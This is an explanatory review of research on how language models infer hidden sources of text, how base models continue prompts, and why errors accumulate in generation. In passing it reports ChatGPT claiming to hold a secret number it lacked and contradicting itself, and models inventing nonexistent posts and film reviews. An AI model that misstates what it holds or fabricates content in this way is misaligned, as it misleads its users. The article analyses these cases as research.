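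Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from processes of this kind and looked for the belief states in the numbers that the layers pass along. One process had three states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear formula fitted to the 64 numbers at the last layer recovered the fractal, even on texts left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, the recovered points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

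A second process had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). So these networks kept information they would need only later, even though training scored them one token at a time. The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the networks reach these beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

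Piotrowski and colleagues argued in 2025 that transformers carry out a constrained form of the update. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested a case very close to the sun-and-rain example. Their text consists of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol gives the value of a hidden cause, plus or minus, and each of the other two matches it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the alphabet the group uses. An ideal reader adds up the log-odds from these two clues. When the probability is 0.8, each clue counts for log 4, so two that agree count for twice that and two that conflict cancel out, as "sun" and "rain" do.

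For one of the three alphabets, the models were never trained to infer the cause from both clues, so they had to apply the method they learned on the other two. They largely succeeded, with an error about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random guesser. When the researchers altered the internal representation of the belief, the predictions shifted in line with Bayes' rule. Each of the 45 networks has 4,051 parameters, while a commercial model has billions.

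A model reading ordinary text has many things to infer at once, such as the topic, the tone and who is speaking. Tracking a separate probability for every combination would be unmanageable. Five independent variables with three values each have 243 combinations, but ten numbers are enough to describe beliefs about each variable separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a follow-up by Shai's group, reports that transformers trained on several hidden processes at once keep a separate belief for each, in nearly independent parts of the network's activity.

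All of these experiments used artificial symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to ordinary language by having one model write English while a hidden variable nudged the model's internal activity in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from 400,000 of these documents. Its internal activity identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writer. A comparison model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any direction, scored 52% on the same documents. The two models did equally well on the opening stretch of each document, before the first change of direction, because knowing the ring doesn't help there.

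Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the planted variable, whereas a token in the sun-and-rain example shifts the log-odds towards the true source by 0.83 nats on average. A real rollout could therefore take far longer than 20 tokens to settle on a subtle feature of its source, but settle on an obvious one, such as the language, almost at once.

Evidence from large models trained on ordinary text is more limited. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might encode beliefs, without knowing in advance what the beliefs would be about. Of 13 candidates, five passed the main test, which required position inside the shape to predict the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of these also changed the text as expected when Levinson shifted the model's activity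 along it. It seemed to concern grammatical person, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of a randomly assembled control. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions came close to the true curve, and its internal activity lay on smooth, curved surfaces that tracked the curve's centre and width. They then moved the centre from 300 to 700 after the thousandth number. The predicted centre followed quickly, but the predicted range widened sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An exact predictor that assumed the source never changes would have adapted much more slowly, so the model evidently allows for sources that change.

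How strongly a model holds a belief can also differ from what Bayes' rule requires. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses, then added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. For an ideal observer, the old evidence always counts as 64 tosses. When the models had read the tosses one by one, it counted as 20 to 53. When they had read only the totals, it counted as 9 to 151, and larger models came no closer to 64. If the models first reasoned in writing and put the counts into the context, the figure was 58 to 67 in both cases. Li and colleagues conclude that a model holds an answer without the evidence behind it, and recomputes the weight of that evidence from the text each time. So the odds in a real rollout will not multiply by exactly four at each "sun", and wording can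 change how quickly the model commits.

### Games with a secret

If an exact predictor writes the same texts as someone who chose a source at the start, nobody can tell the two apart by reading the text. This makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot picks an object before a game of Twenty Questions. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game, the model is told to choose a word from a fixed list and loses as soon as its answers contradict one another. A model could pass that test by answering consistently, without choosing a word.

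*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studies Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which a player tries to guess one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. Instead of choosing a number at the start, the host can respond to each guess by drawing a random number from those that fit its earlier answers, scoring the guess against it and then forgetting it. In simulations, games against this host took an average of 5.92 guesses, the same as games against a host that kept one number throughout.

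To detect a missing secret, one has to go back to the same point in a game and ask more than once, as Shanahan and colleagues proposed with their idea of regenerating the final reply. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this into a systematic test. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the clues, including the one it had just named. To pass, a model had to confirm its own word and reject the rest. They ran the same test on a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the share of 50 games that four open models, with 20 to 235 billion parameters, passed:

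| What the model could read | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Also all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Also private notes, rewritten at every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model restricted to the public conversation must fail. If two words both fit the conversation so far, the model reads the same text whichever one is the secret. It therefore gives each possible reply the same probability in both cases, and these probabilities can't be right for both words. Stored intermediate results don't help, because the program computes them from the same tokens. The proof assumes, however, that either word could have been the secret. A model that always chose "elephant" after a certain opening could work out the word again at each turn and stay consistent. The low scores in the first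 row suggest that the models rarely do this.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, it claimed to have picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the players guessed it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that didn't fit its own answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten the number.

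ChatGPT had no secret number, and it also failed to work out what its earlier answers implied. The missing secret alone does not explain these contradictions, because the host that draws a new number each time never contradicts itself. In the simulations, a host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and the five real games best fit a figure of about 30%. A model can hold the number in its private reasoning only if the system keeps that reasoning from one turn to the next, as some newer systems do.

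### Cutting the feedback

If a rollout settles on a source because the model reads its own samples, it should not settle when those samples are kept out of the context. In the sun-and-rain example, the probability of A would then stay at 0.50 for every token. About 1% of 20-token runs would contain 16 or more of the same word, compared with 63% when the model reads its samples.

In 2026, Claudio Irrgang tested the effect of feeding generated characters back into small transformers that write one character at a time. The main system combined models of two languages. When the program fed each character back, the differences between the component models' predictions grew by about 0.69 nats per character at every temperature tested. They stopped accumulating when the program kept sampling with the same weights and random seeds but no longer fed the characters back. With feedback, the first 1,000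 characters of a generated text did not predict which language would dominate it, and the text took about 1,200 characters to settle into one language.

Part of this result is true by definition, since nothing can accumulate in a context that never changes. Irrgang found that the growth in divergence hardly depended on which characters the program fed back, or how many, provided they varied. Divergence still grew when the program fed back only a tiny share of them, or fed them back after a delay of 100 steps. The growth therefore doesn't show that the models were inferring a source from what they had written.

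The rollouts only partly fit the idea of steady narrowing. In a model trained on both languages, text generated without feedback stayed in one language about 95% of the time, usually the language of the opening. With feedback, agreement with the opening language fell from 79% to 54%, and the typical rollout changed language three times. An exact predictor trained on documents that were each in one language would almost never switch. After a few lines in one language, the odds against the other would be enormous, and each further character would raise them.

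## How base models behave when left to continue a text

The simplest test of a base model is to give it only the marker that opens every document and let it write. A 2024 blog post, *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs*, reports what several open models produced. Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic problem, correctly answered "b", and ended the document. Mistral's base model began an article on the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. OLMo 1.7 wrote a forum question from a programmer who couldn't read a variable from another file, and JetMoE wrote the first lines of a C program.

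All four are recognisable kinds of document. The post looked only at each model's most likely continuation, so these examples don't show how often a model writes each kind. The post took Llama 3's problem as a sign that Meta had put exam-style questions and answers into the training text, because ordinary web pages contain few of them. This method is unreliable, since JetMoE's output showed no sign of a similar practice that its developers openly describe.

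*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measured how closely texts by SmolLM, a family of small models, resemble the training data. Texts written without a prompt resembled it more closely than continuations of a 1,000-token passage did. The resemblance weakened as the texts grew longer. The paper takes this as a sign that the models generalise to some extent, though accumulating errors could also weaken the resemblance.

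### How the prompt sets the speaker

The last few tokens of a prompt can determine whose words a base model writes next. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses base models to imitate people on Reddit and people talking to chatbots. For Reddit, the prompt consists of the thread's title, the original post and the replies so far, each with a username in front, then one more username and a colon. It doesn't instruct the model to imitate anybody. For chatbot logs, the prompt ends with "User:", so the model writes the human's next message. If the prompt ended with "Assistant:", the same model would write the chatbot's reply.

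When the prompt doesn't identify the speaker, the model supplies one. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked questions such as "Are you conscious?" of Pythia-410M, a small base model trained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common. In 42,500 continuations, "you" never referred to a machine. The speakers were people who suited the layout of the prompt, such as an interviewee answering a reporter or someone discussing meditation.

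A document can describe any number of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, the model has to predict what each character will do from what that character wants and knows.

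Characters can also appear in a text without introduction. While solving a problem about Pascal's triangle, the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base broke off to write "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking." The text briefly read like the words of an embarrassed speaker, then returned to ordinary mathematics with a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the transcript.

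### Questions, answers and more questions

An assistant ends its response with a special token, but a base model learns to produce one only at the end of a document. On a page of exercises, an answer is most likely to be followed by another exercise, so a base model may well write one. It may also skip the answer and write another question, as the early GPT model did with the moon-landing request.

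Base models vary widely in how often they answer a question rather than just continue the text. Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and had another model judge which of the two each response did. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the prompt first described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it.

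*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models write the user's next message after an answer. The models had probably already been trained as assistants, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. In 78.5% of cases, the Qwen models restated the original question. For example, after correctly answering how many opponents John had lost to at arm-wrestling, the model had the "user" ask exactly the same question again, which people rarely do. A base model might do better, since its training covers both sides of a dialogue equally.

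### Skill that depends on the text so far

Janus's examples from GPT-3 showed that changing the prompt can raise or lower a model's score. One reason is that the text so far is evidence about how good its author is. Suppose half of all worked solutions come from careful writers, who make a mistake in 1% of steps, and half from careless ones, who make a mistake in 20%. An exact predictor assigns a probability of 10.5% to a mistake in the first step. After ten correct steps, the author is probably careful, and the probability of a mistake in the next step falls to 3%. If the first step is wrong, the probability for the second rises to 19%, even though the predictor's mathematical ability is the same in both cases.

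But the skill that a prompt implies is not always a good guide to the skill that follows. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives their average scores, in per cent, with different text around the question:

| Text around the question | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
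| Description of an assistant that reasons before it answers | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat format | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| None | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The prompt describing a methodical solver gave the worst results. Some of the drop may come from answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, a bare question resembles the start of a training document more closely than a question with an introduction does. Resemblance to the training text predicts these scores better than the expertise of the character in the prompt.

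### Invented blog posts and invented films

The same disagreement arises over made-up content. In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes doubts that thinking of a model as a simulator adds much to asking which token would come next in the training data. One of her examples is a prompt that introduces a blog post about language models, gives the title "The Future Of NLP", and goes straight on to questions about the post. Asked what the post says about the history of the field, the model wrote that the field had evolved rapidly over the past few decades and that new models had made applications such as machine translation possible. The post did not exist, and Barnes calls the answer an offscreen-text hallucination because the model writes as if the prompt contained the post's text.

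If a text has a title and questions about a post, but no post, an honest reader would point out that the post is missing. A base model may describe it anyway, since many training documents have lost part of their text, perhaps because it was in an image or because the software that cleaned the page removed it. Suppose 100 training documents have a title followed directly by questions and answers. In 95 of them, the post existed and the person answering had read it. In the other five, there was never a post, and the answer points that out. When there is no post, a predictor that matches these documents will still describe one 95% of the time, even though everyone who wrote them was honest.

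*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, which had written reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. If the model were simulating these characters, one might expect them to admit they had never heard of the film, but none did. The essay points out that people online rarely ask about films that don't exist, and that people who haven't seen a film rarely reply to say so. The training text therefore contains many opinions about films but few admissions of ignorance.

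Readers defended the simulator account. One suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock, from *Star Trek*, in a world where the film exists. Spock is fictional anyway, so it is unclear why a world without the film would be the right one to simulate. Another said that, given Barnes's prompt, they would also have assumed they were supposed to invent the post.

These replies work, but they change what the simulator account predicts. If the source of a text includes how people came to write it and what happened to the page afterwards, the account also predicts an invented post. But that prediction comes from knowing about web pages, not from knowing that the character is honest. It is also easy to pick a suitable world after seeing the output, and the reader who proposed the alternative Spock thought this kind of reframing was possible in nearly every case. Asking about the training text is the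 better way to predict invented content.

One could test the difference by adding a sentence to Barnes's prompt saying that the prompt contains the entire text of the post. An honest character should admit that the post is missing whether or not the prompt includes this sentence. The training-text account predicts more admissions when the sentence is included, because documents with such a sentence are less likely to have lost their text. The accounts also differ on what the model would write as the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run. A simulation of the world would produce the true result, but Barnes expects the model to write what a person would have made up.

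Šekrst gave OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model, the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six candidate next words. "Access" got 0.96, while "feelings", which a reader familiar with chatbots might expect, got 0.0013. In web text similar to the model's training data, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings". The model favored "access" by more than 700 to 1, so word counts explain the direction of its preference but not its size. An AI character could also truthfully say that it lacks access to something, so the result fits the training-text account without ruling out the other.

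How people explain a model's behavior can affect what they expect training to fix. Barnes had heard someone argue that no training could teach a model to distinguish text it invented from text in the prompt, because in both cases the model would be simulating a person reading a page. She replied that copying a quotation from the context and making one up are quite different computations, so there should be some way to tell them apart.

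### How often base models sound like assistants

Web text now includes many conversations with chatbots, so a base model can learn to write like a chatbot. Šekrst measured how often this happens in OLMo 2 1B, whose four trillion tokens of training text include such conversations. When the prompts concerned consciousness and feelings, the finished base model wrote as an AI in the first person in 1.8% of continuations. The rate had levelled off early in training. It rose to 31.1% after the first stage of assistant training.

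The base model wrote about AIs in 29% of continuations, far more often than it wrote as one. Across its training, 74% of the first-person passages came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When the same questions came in a plain question-and-answer layout, the rate of first-person passages was only 0.8%. The base model could write a chatbot's lines when the story included one, but it seldom took that role otherwise.

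Šekrst's counts of the training text help explain this. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 730 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of the web collection, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. It occurs about 1,700 times in the dialogues for the first stage of assistant training, which contain only 0.65 billion tokens. These results come from a small model and a narrow set of questions, so the rates could be quite different for larger models or other prompts.

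Larger base models seem to contain some of the assistant's character without its identity as an AI. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the assistant. When their activity was pushed in that direction, the base versions of these models tended to complete openings such as "My job is to" as helpful humans, and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes much less often.

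A model can also answer questions as readily as an assistant without ever calling itself an AI, as the Qwen2.5 models do. This may come largely from the training text developers choose. VentureBeat reports that developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, so many models released as base models have already learned from it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) adds that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained partly on other models' output.

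In 2026, Arcee AI released two base versions of its 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large. One was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens. The other, TrueBase, is a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens, before training included any instruction data. Comparing how they continue the same prompts would show roughly how much the later training contributes to the assistant's voice, although the finished version has also seen more text of every kind.

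Even finished assistants lose much of their assistant voice when the special tokens that mark each speaker's turn are missing. In Šekrst's tests of models after the first stage of assistant training, removing these tokens cut first-person AI talk from 31.1% to 7.1%. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models short openings such as "Actually," without the tokens. The models had all been trained as assistants or to reason, but they wrote programs, fiction, sermons and exam questions. One DeepSeek model wrote a chat log in a common data format, with a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt".

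### Whether base models recognise machine-written text

Barnes expected that future models would often be able to detect when their context came from a language model. They might then imitate older models whose writing was in their training text. This would be a problem for long rollouts, because the model's own earlier output would lead it to write less like a person.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested a related ability, whether a model responds differently to its own writing than to other models' writing. It measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours a few. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was given answers to 20 questions, written by its own chat version and by chat models from four other companies. Its entropy was nearly the same for all of them. The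 base version of OLMo-3 32B was given text it had generated itself, and it showed no difference either. A difference appeared only after assistant training.

Base models do respond to how predictable a text is. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a context and found that the change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change, and S is the token's surprise, the same quantity as the loss in training. The constants a and β come from fitting the data. For the base model β was close to zero, so a token that was exactly as surprising as expected left the entropy about the same, and a less surprising one lowered it. When the base model generated text at a low temperature, which favours unsurprising tokens, its entropy fell as the text grew. At temperature 1 it stayed roughly level.

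All of this could happen without the model recognising that a machine wrote the text. Very predictable human writing would have the same effect, since each predictable word is evidence that the next will be predictable too. These experiments also don't test Barnes's forecast directly, because language models wrote all the answers, and a base model could have identified them all as machine-written without responding to any of them differently. A direct test would compare the model's predictions after human and machine passages that are equally predictable to it.

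## Why a good predictor can be a poor generator

Under teacher forcing, a bad prediction raises the loss only once, but in a rollout, a bad token stays in the context and affects every prediction after it. This would not matter for an exact predictor, whose rollouts would be just like the training documents. Real models are only nearly exact, and their small prediction errors can have large effects on what they write.

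### Two models that predict well and write badly

In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Greenblatt describes two imaginary models that show how large these effects can be. The first is a good language model with an extra token in its vocabulary, a marker that never occurs in any training document. Until the marker first appears in the context, the model gives it a probability of 1% at every step and scales down the other probabilities accordingly. After that, the model gives the marker a probability of 100%, so it writes nothing else.

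This barely affects the model's score as a predictor. The probability of each true token falls to 0.99 times what it was, which adds −ln(0.99), or about 0.010 nats, to the loss. In a rollout, however, the program has a 1% chance of sampling the marker at every step. Half of all rollouts contain it by the 69th token, and after 1,000 tokens the share is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

So 99.996% of these rollouts could not have come from the training data. Making the marker rarer only delays the problem. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the extra loss is 0.0001 nats, and 63% of rollouts still contain the marker after 10,000 tokens.

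No training document contains the marker, so the training loss doesn't include any predictions made after it. The model could switch to insults or faulty code instead of repeating the marker, and its loss would be the same.

Greenblatt's second model doesn't incur even the small extra loss. Suppose every training document starts with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. As with Yudkowsky's hash page, a model that can't break the hash function has to guess, so the two halves don't match in its own rollouts. Checking whether they match is much easier than producing a match, so a network could make this check after 60 tokens and distinguish training documents from its own output. It could then predict the documents just as well as before and write anything in its rollouts.

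A perfect predictor would have neither problem. It would give the marker a probability of zero, because the marker never follows anything in the data. On the hash documents, it would give the right probabilities for the second half, which would require breaking the hash function. The halves would then match in its rollouts too, so the check would reveal nothing. More generally, its rollouts match the training data, so they never reach a context that training didn't cover.

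These examples show what a network with a low loss could do, and real networks may behave differently. No developer adds such a marker, and a network's behaviour in an unfamiliar context depends on its design and training. As evidence from practice, Greenblatt noted that models sampled at temperature 1 often fall into repetition that would be extremely unlikely in human text, but was not certain that this gap was the cause.

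Barnes made a related objection in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. She had the impression that janus expected a long rollout to remain a reasonably accurate simulation. For the models of the time, she expected errors to accumulate and the text to leave the training distribution fairly quickly, after which it would be unclear what a correct continuation was. A reader replied that janus's own long simulations probably involved a fair amount of human input, such as choosing which branches to keep. That would make a large difference, because discarding a bad branch also removes its errors from the context.

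### Exposure bias and the drift of entropy

Researchers knew about this problem before large language models existed. It also occurs in imitation learning, where a program might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the program has few examples of how to steer back, because good drivers rarely go there.

In text generation, this problem is usually called exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to true text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues with formalising the idea. That paper introduced scheduled sampling, in which the training program sometimes replaces a true token in the model's input with one the model sampled, and does so more often as training goes on.

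Scheduled sampling gives the model practice with its own output, but the prediction target still comes from the original document. Suppose the document reads "a nurse spoke softly" and the program replaces "nurse" with "dog". The next word in the document is still "spoke", so training rewards the model for predicting that a dog spoke. (Another proposal from 2015, by Ranzato and colleagues, was to use reinforcement learning.)

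In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), Braverman, Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch directly. If a model's predicted probabilities were exactly right, its generated text would have the same distribution as human text, so the average entropy of its predictions while generating would equal its average loss on human text. Any difference is a sign of error. The results are given as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss or entropy and corresponds roughly to the number of plausible next words. All four models' predictions became more uncertain as they generated more text. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations, and the smallest rise among the other three models was from 28.1 to 34.7.

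A perplexity of 23.7 is a loss of about 3.2 nats, so Greenblatt's marker would have raised GPT-2's loss by only a third of one per cent. Braverman and colleagues proved that a model this close to the best possible one can still generate very different text. If the loss is ε above the minimum, the gap between loss and entropy for rollouts of T tokens can be as large as roughly

√(2ε(T + 1)) × log M

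where M is the size of the vocabulary. No prediction can have an entropy above log M, so the formula guarantees nothing once the square root reaches 1. For an ε of 0.010, that happens at about 50 tokens. This is a worst case, and the measured drift was much smaller.

Those four models are old and small by current standards. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text and writing up to 1,024 more. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, but their entropy on their own text rose as that text grew longer.

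On Wikipedia and stories, larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones. The gap between entropy and loss scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the gap shrank faster as models grew.

To explain the difference, Cao and colleagues used a simple model in which rare tokens play much the same part as Greenblatt's marker. Human text contains a great many rare words, and a model has to give each of them some probability. If the program samples one that the model saw only once in training, the model has learned little about what follows it, and its later predictions become vague. Suppose the frequency of the token at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α. With m training examples, the chance of producing a token seen only once is then proportional to

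m^(1/α − 1)

In code, common tokens account for more of the text, and α is about 1.5, so the power is −0.33. A thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth. In one of the text collections, α is 1.11 and the power is −0.10, so the same reduction would take ten billion times as much data. These predictions come close to the measured values, but there are only three collections of text, so the match could be partly luck.

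The drift isn't always visible. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the entropy of a base model's text stayed roughly level at temperature 1. Most users never see the drift because chat systems suppress it. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature and training a model to follow instructions both reduce entropy but raise the loss on human text. The model writes more coherently because it loses some of the variety of human writing. In the largest models, instruction training pushed entropy below the loss, which tends to make text repetitive.

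Cao and colleagues proved that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method lowers the probability of any token that would make later predictions more uncertain. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because the model never continues from its own tokens during training. The method isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every candidate token at every step.

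### Whether errors must compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that this kind of error makes autoregressive models a dead end. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

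which falls exponentially with length:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Better training can lower *e*, but halving it only doubles the length of text a model can manage. PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still making this argument in September 2025 and presenting another design, JEPA, as the better approach.

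LeCun's argument is about a real model that is slightly wrong at each step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the chain rule, a common defence of next-token prediction, does not answer it. The chain rule shows only that a next-token predictor could represent any distribution over texts if its probabilities were right.

The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists them: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The last assumption is the easiest to challenge. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, Gwern objected that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, then detect and correct the mistake, so the chance that the answer is wrong rises and then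 falls.

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text moves between two conditions, on track and off track. Suppose a text that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.10. In the long run, it is on track

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

of the time, however long it gets. The chance of a text with no errors at all still falls exponentially. Which figure matters depends on the task. A proof can include a false start if the writer withdraws it, but a bank transfer to the wrong account may be impossible to undo. Miranda is most interested in systems where a program checks each step, because the system can discard a rejected step and sample another.

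Arbuzov and colleagues challenge the assumption of a constant error rate. They divide the tokens into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, and the rest, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

According to one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depend substantially on distant context. If each of these tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are almost never wrong, a 1,000-token answer, with about 90 such tokens, is fully correct about 40% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer would be fully correct about 0.004% of the time.

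This slows the decline, but it is still exponential if 9% of the tokens are key at every length. At 10,000 tokens, 900 would be key, and the chance of a correct answer would be about 0.01%. The decline stops being exponential only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions, but nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on the same task.

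They also point out that sampling several solutions to a mathematics problem and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 points on one benchmark. This is weaker evidence against LeCun than they suggest. Voting could help even if errors were independent, because wrong solutions would tend to reach different wrong answers.

The length of the tasks that models now complete is a more practical reply. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions as LeCun and solve for the length H at which a model with accuracy p per step succeeds half the time:

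H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that is 99% accurate on each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point on single steps therefore makes the manageable task ten times longer. In one set of experiments, models had to repeatedly look up a number and add it to a total within a single reply. GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps with a success rate of at least 80%, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

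Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step, and each step may take many tokens of reasoning. Completing long tasks does not by itself disprove the formula, since a small enough *e* would allow any length, but it leaves the formula with little practical importance. The argument puts no lower bound on *e*, so it sets no limit on the length of task that future models can complete.

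### Errors that lead to more errors

Dropping the assumption of independence can also make the outlook worse. An error in the context may raise the chance of another, in which case reliability falls faster than the formula predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple version. If the basic error rate is q and each earlier error adds to the risk through a coefficient c, the error rate at step t is about

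q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the rate reaches 11% by step 50. The paper includes this example only to build intuition and does not estimate c for any real model.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether such an effect exists. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

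The error rate per turn also rose as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the rise wasn't just one mistake carrying over into later totals. The longer context might have made the task harder, or the models' earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

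Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so the length of the history caused some of the decline. This decline was nearly absent in the largest models tested, which had more than 200 billion parameters. But in every model that answered without reasoning, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, and making the model larger did not help. Since the length was the same in each case, the errors must have caused the difference. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning.

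A good predictor of human text should behave this way. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, one wrong step raised an exact predictor's chance of another from 10.5% to 19%, but its average error rate over many rollouts would still be 10.5% at every step.

A real model adds mistakes of its own. Suppose it can't always do the arithmetic and makes a mistake in 12.5% of first steps instead of 10.5%. It then treats these mistakes as evidence about the writer. The average probability it gives to a careless writer rises from 0.50 to 0.51 after one step, and a little further with each later step. So errors that come from a lack of ability can lead the model to imitate someone less able, which lowers its average performance.

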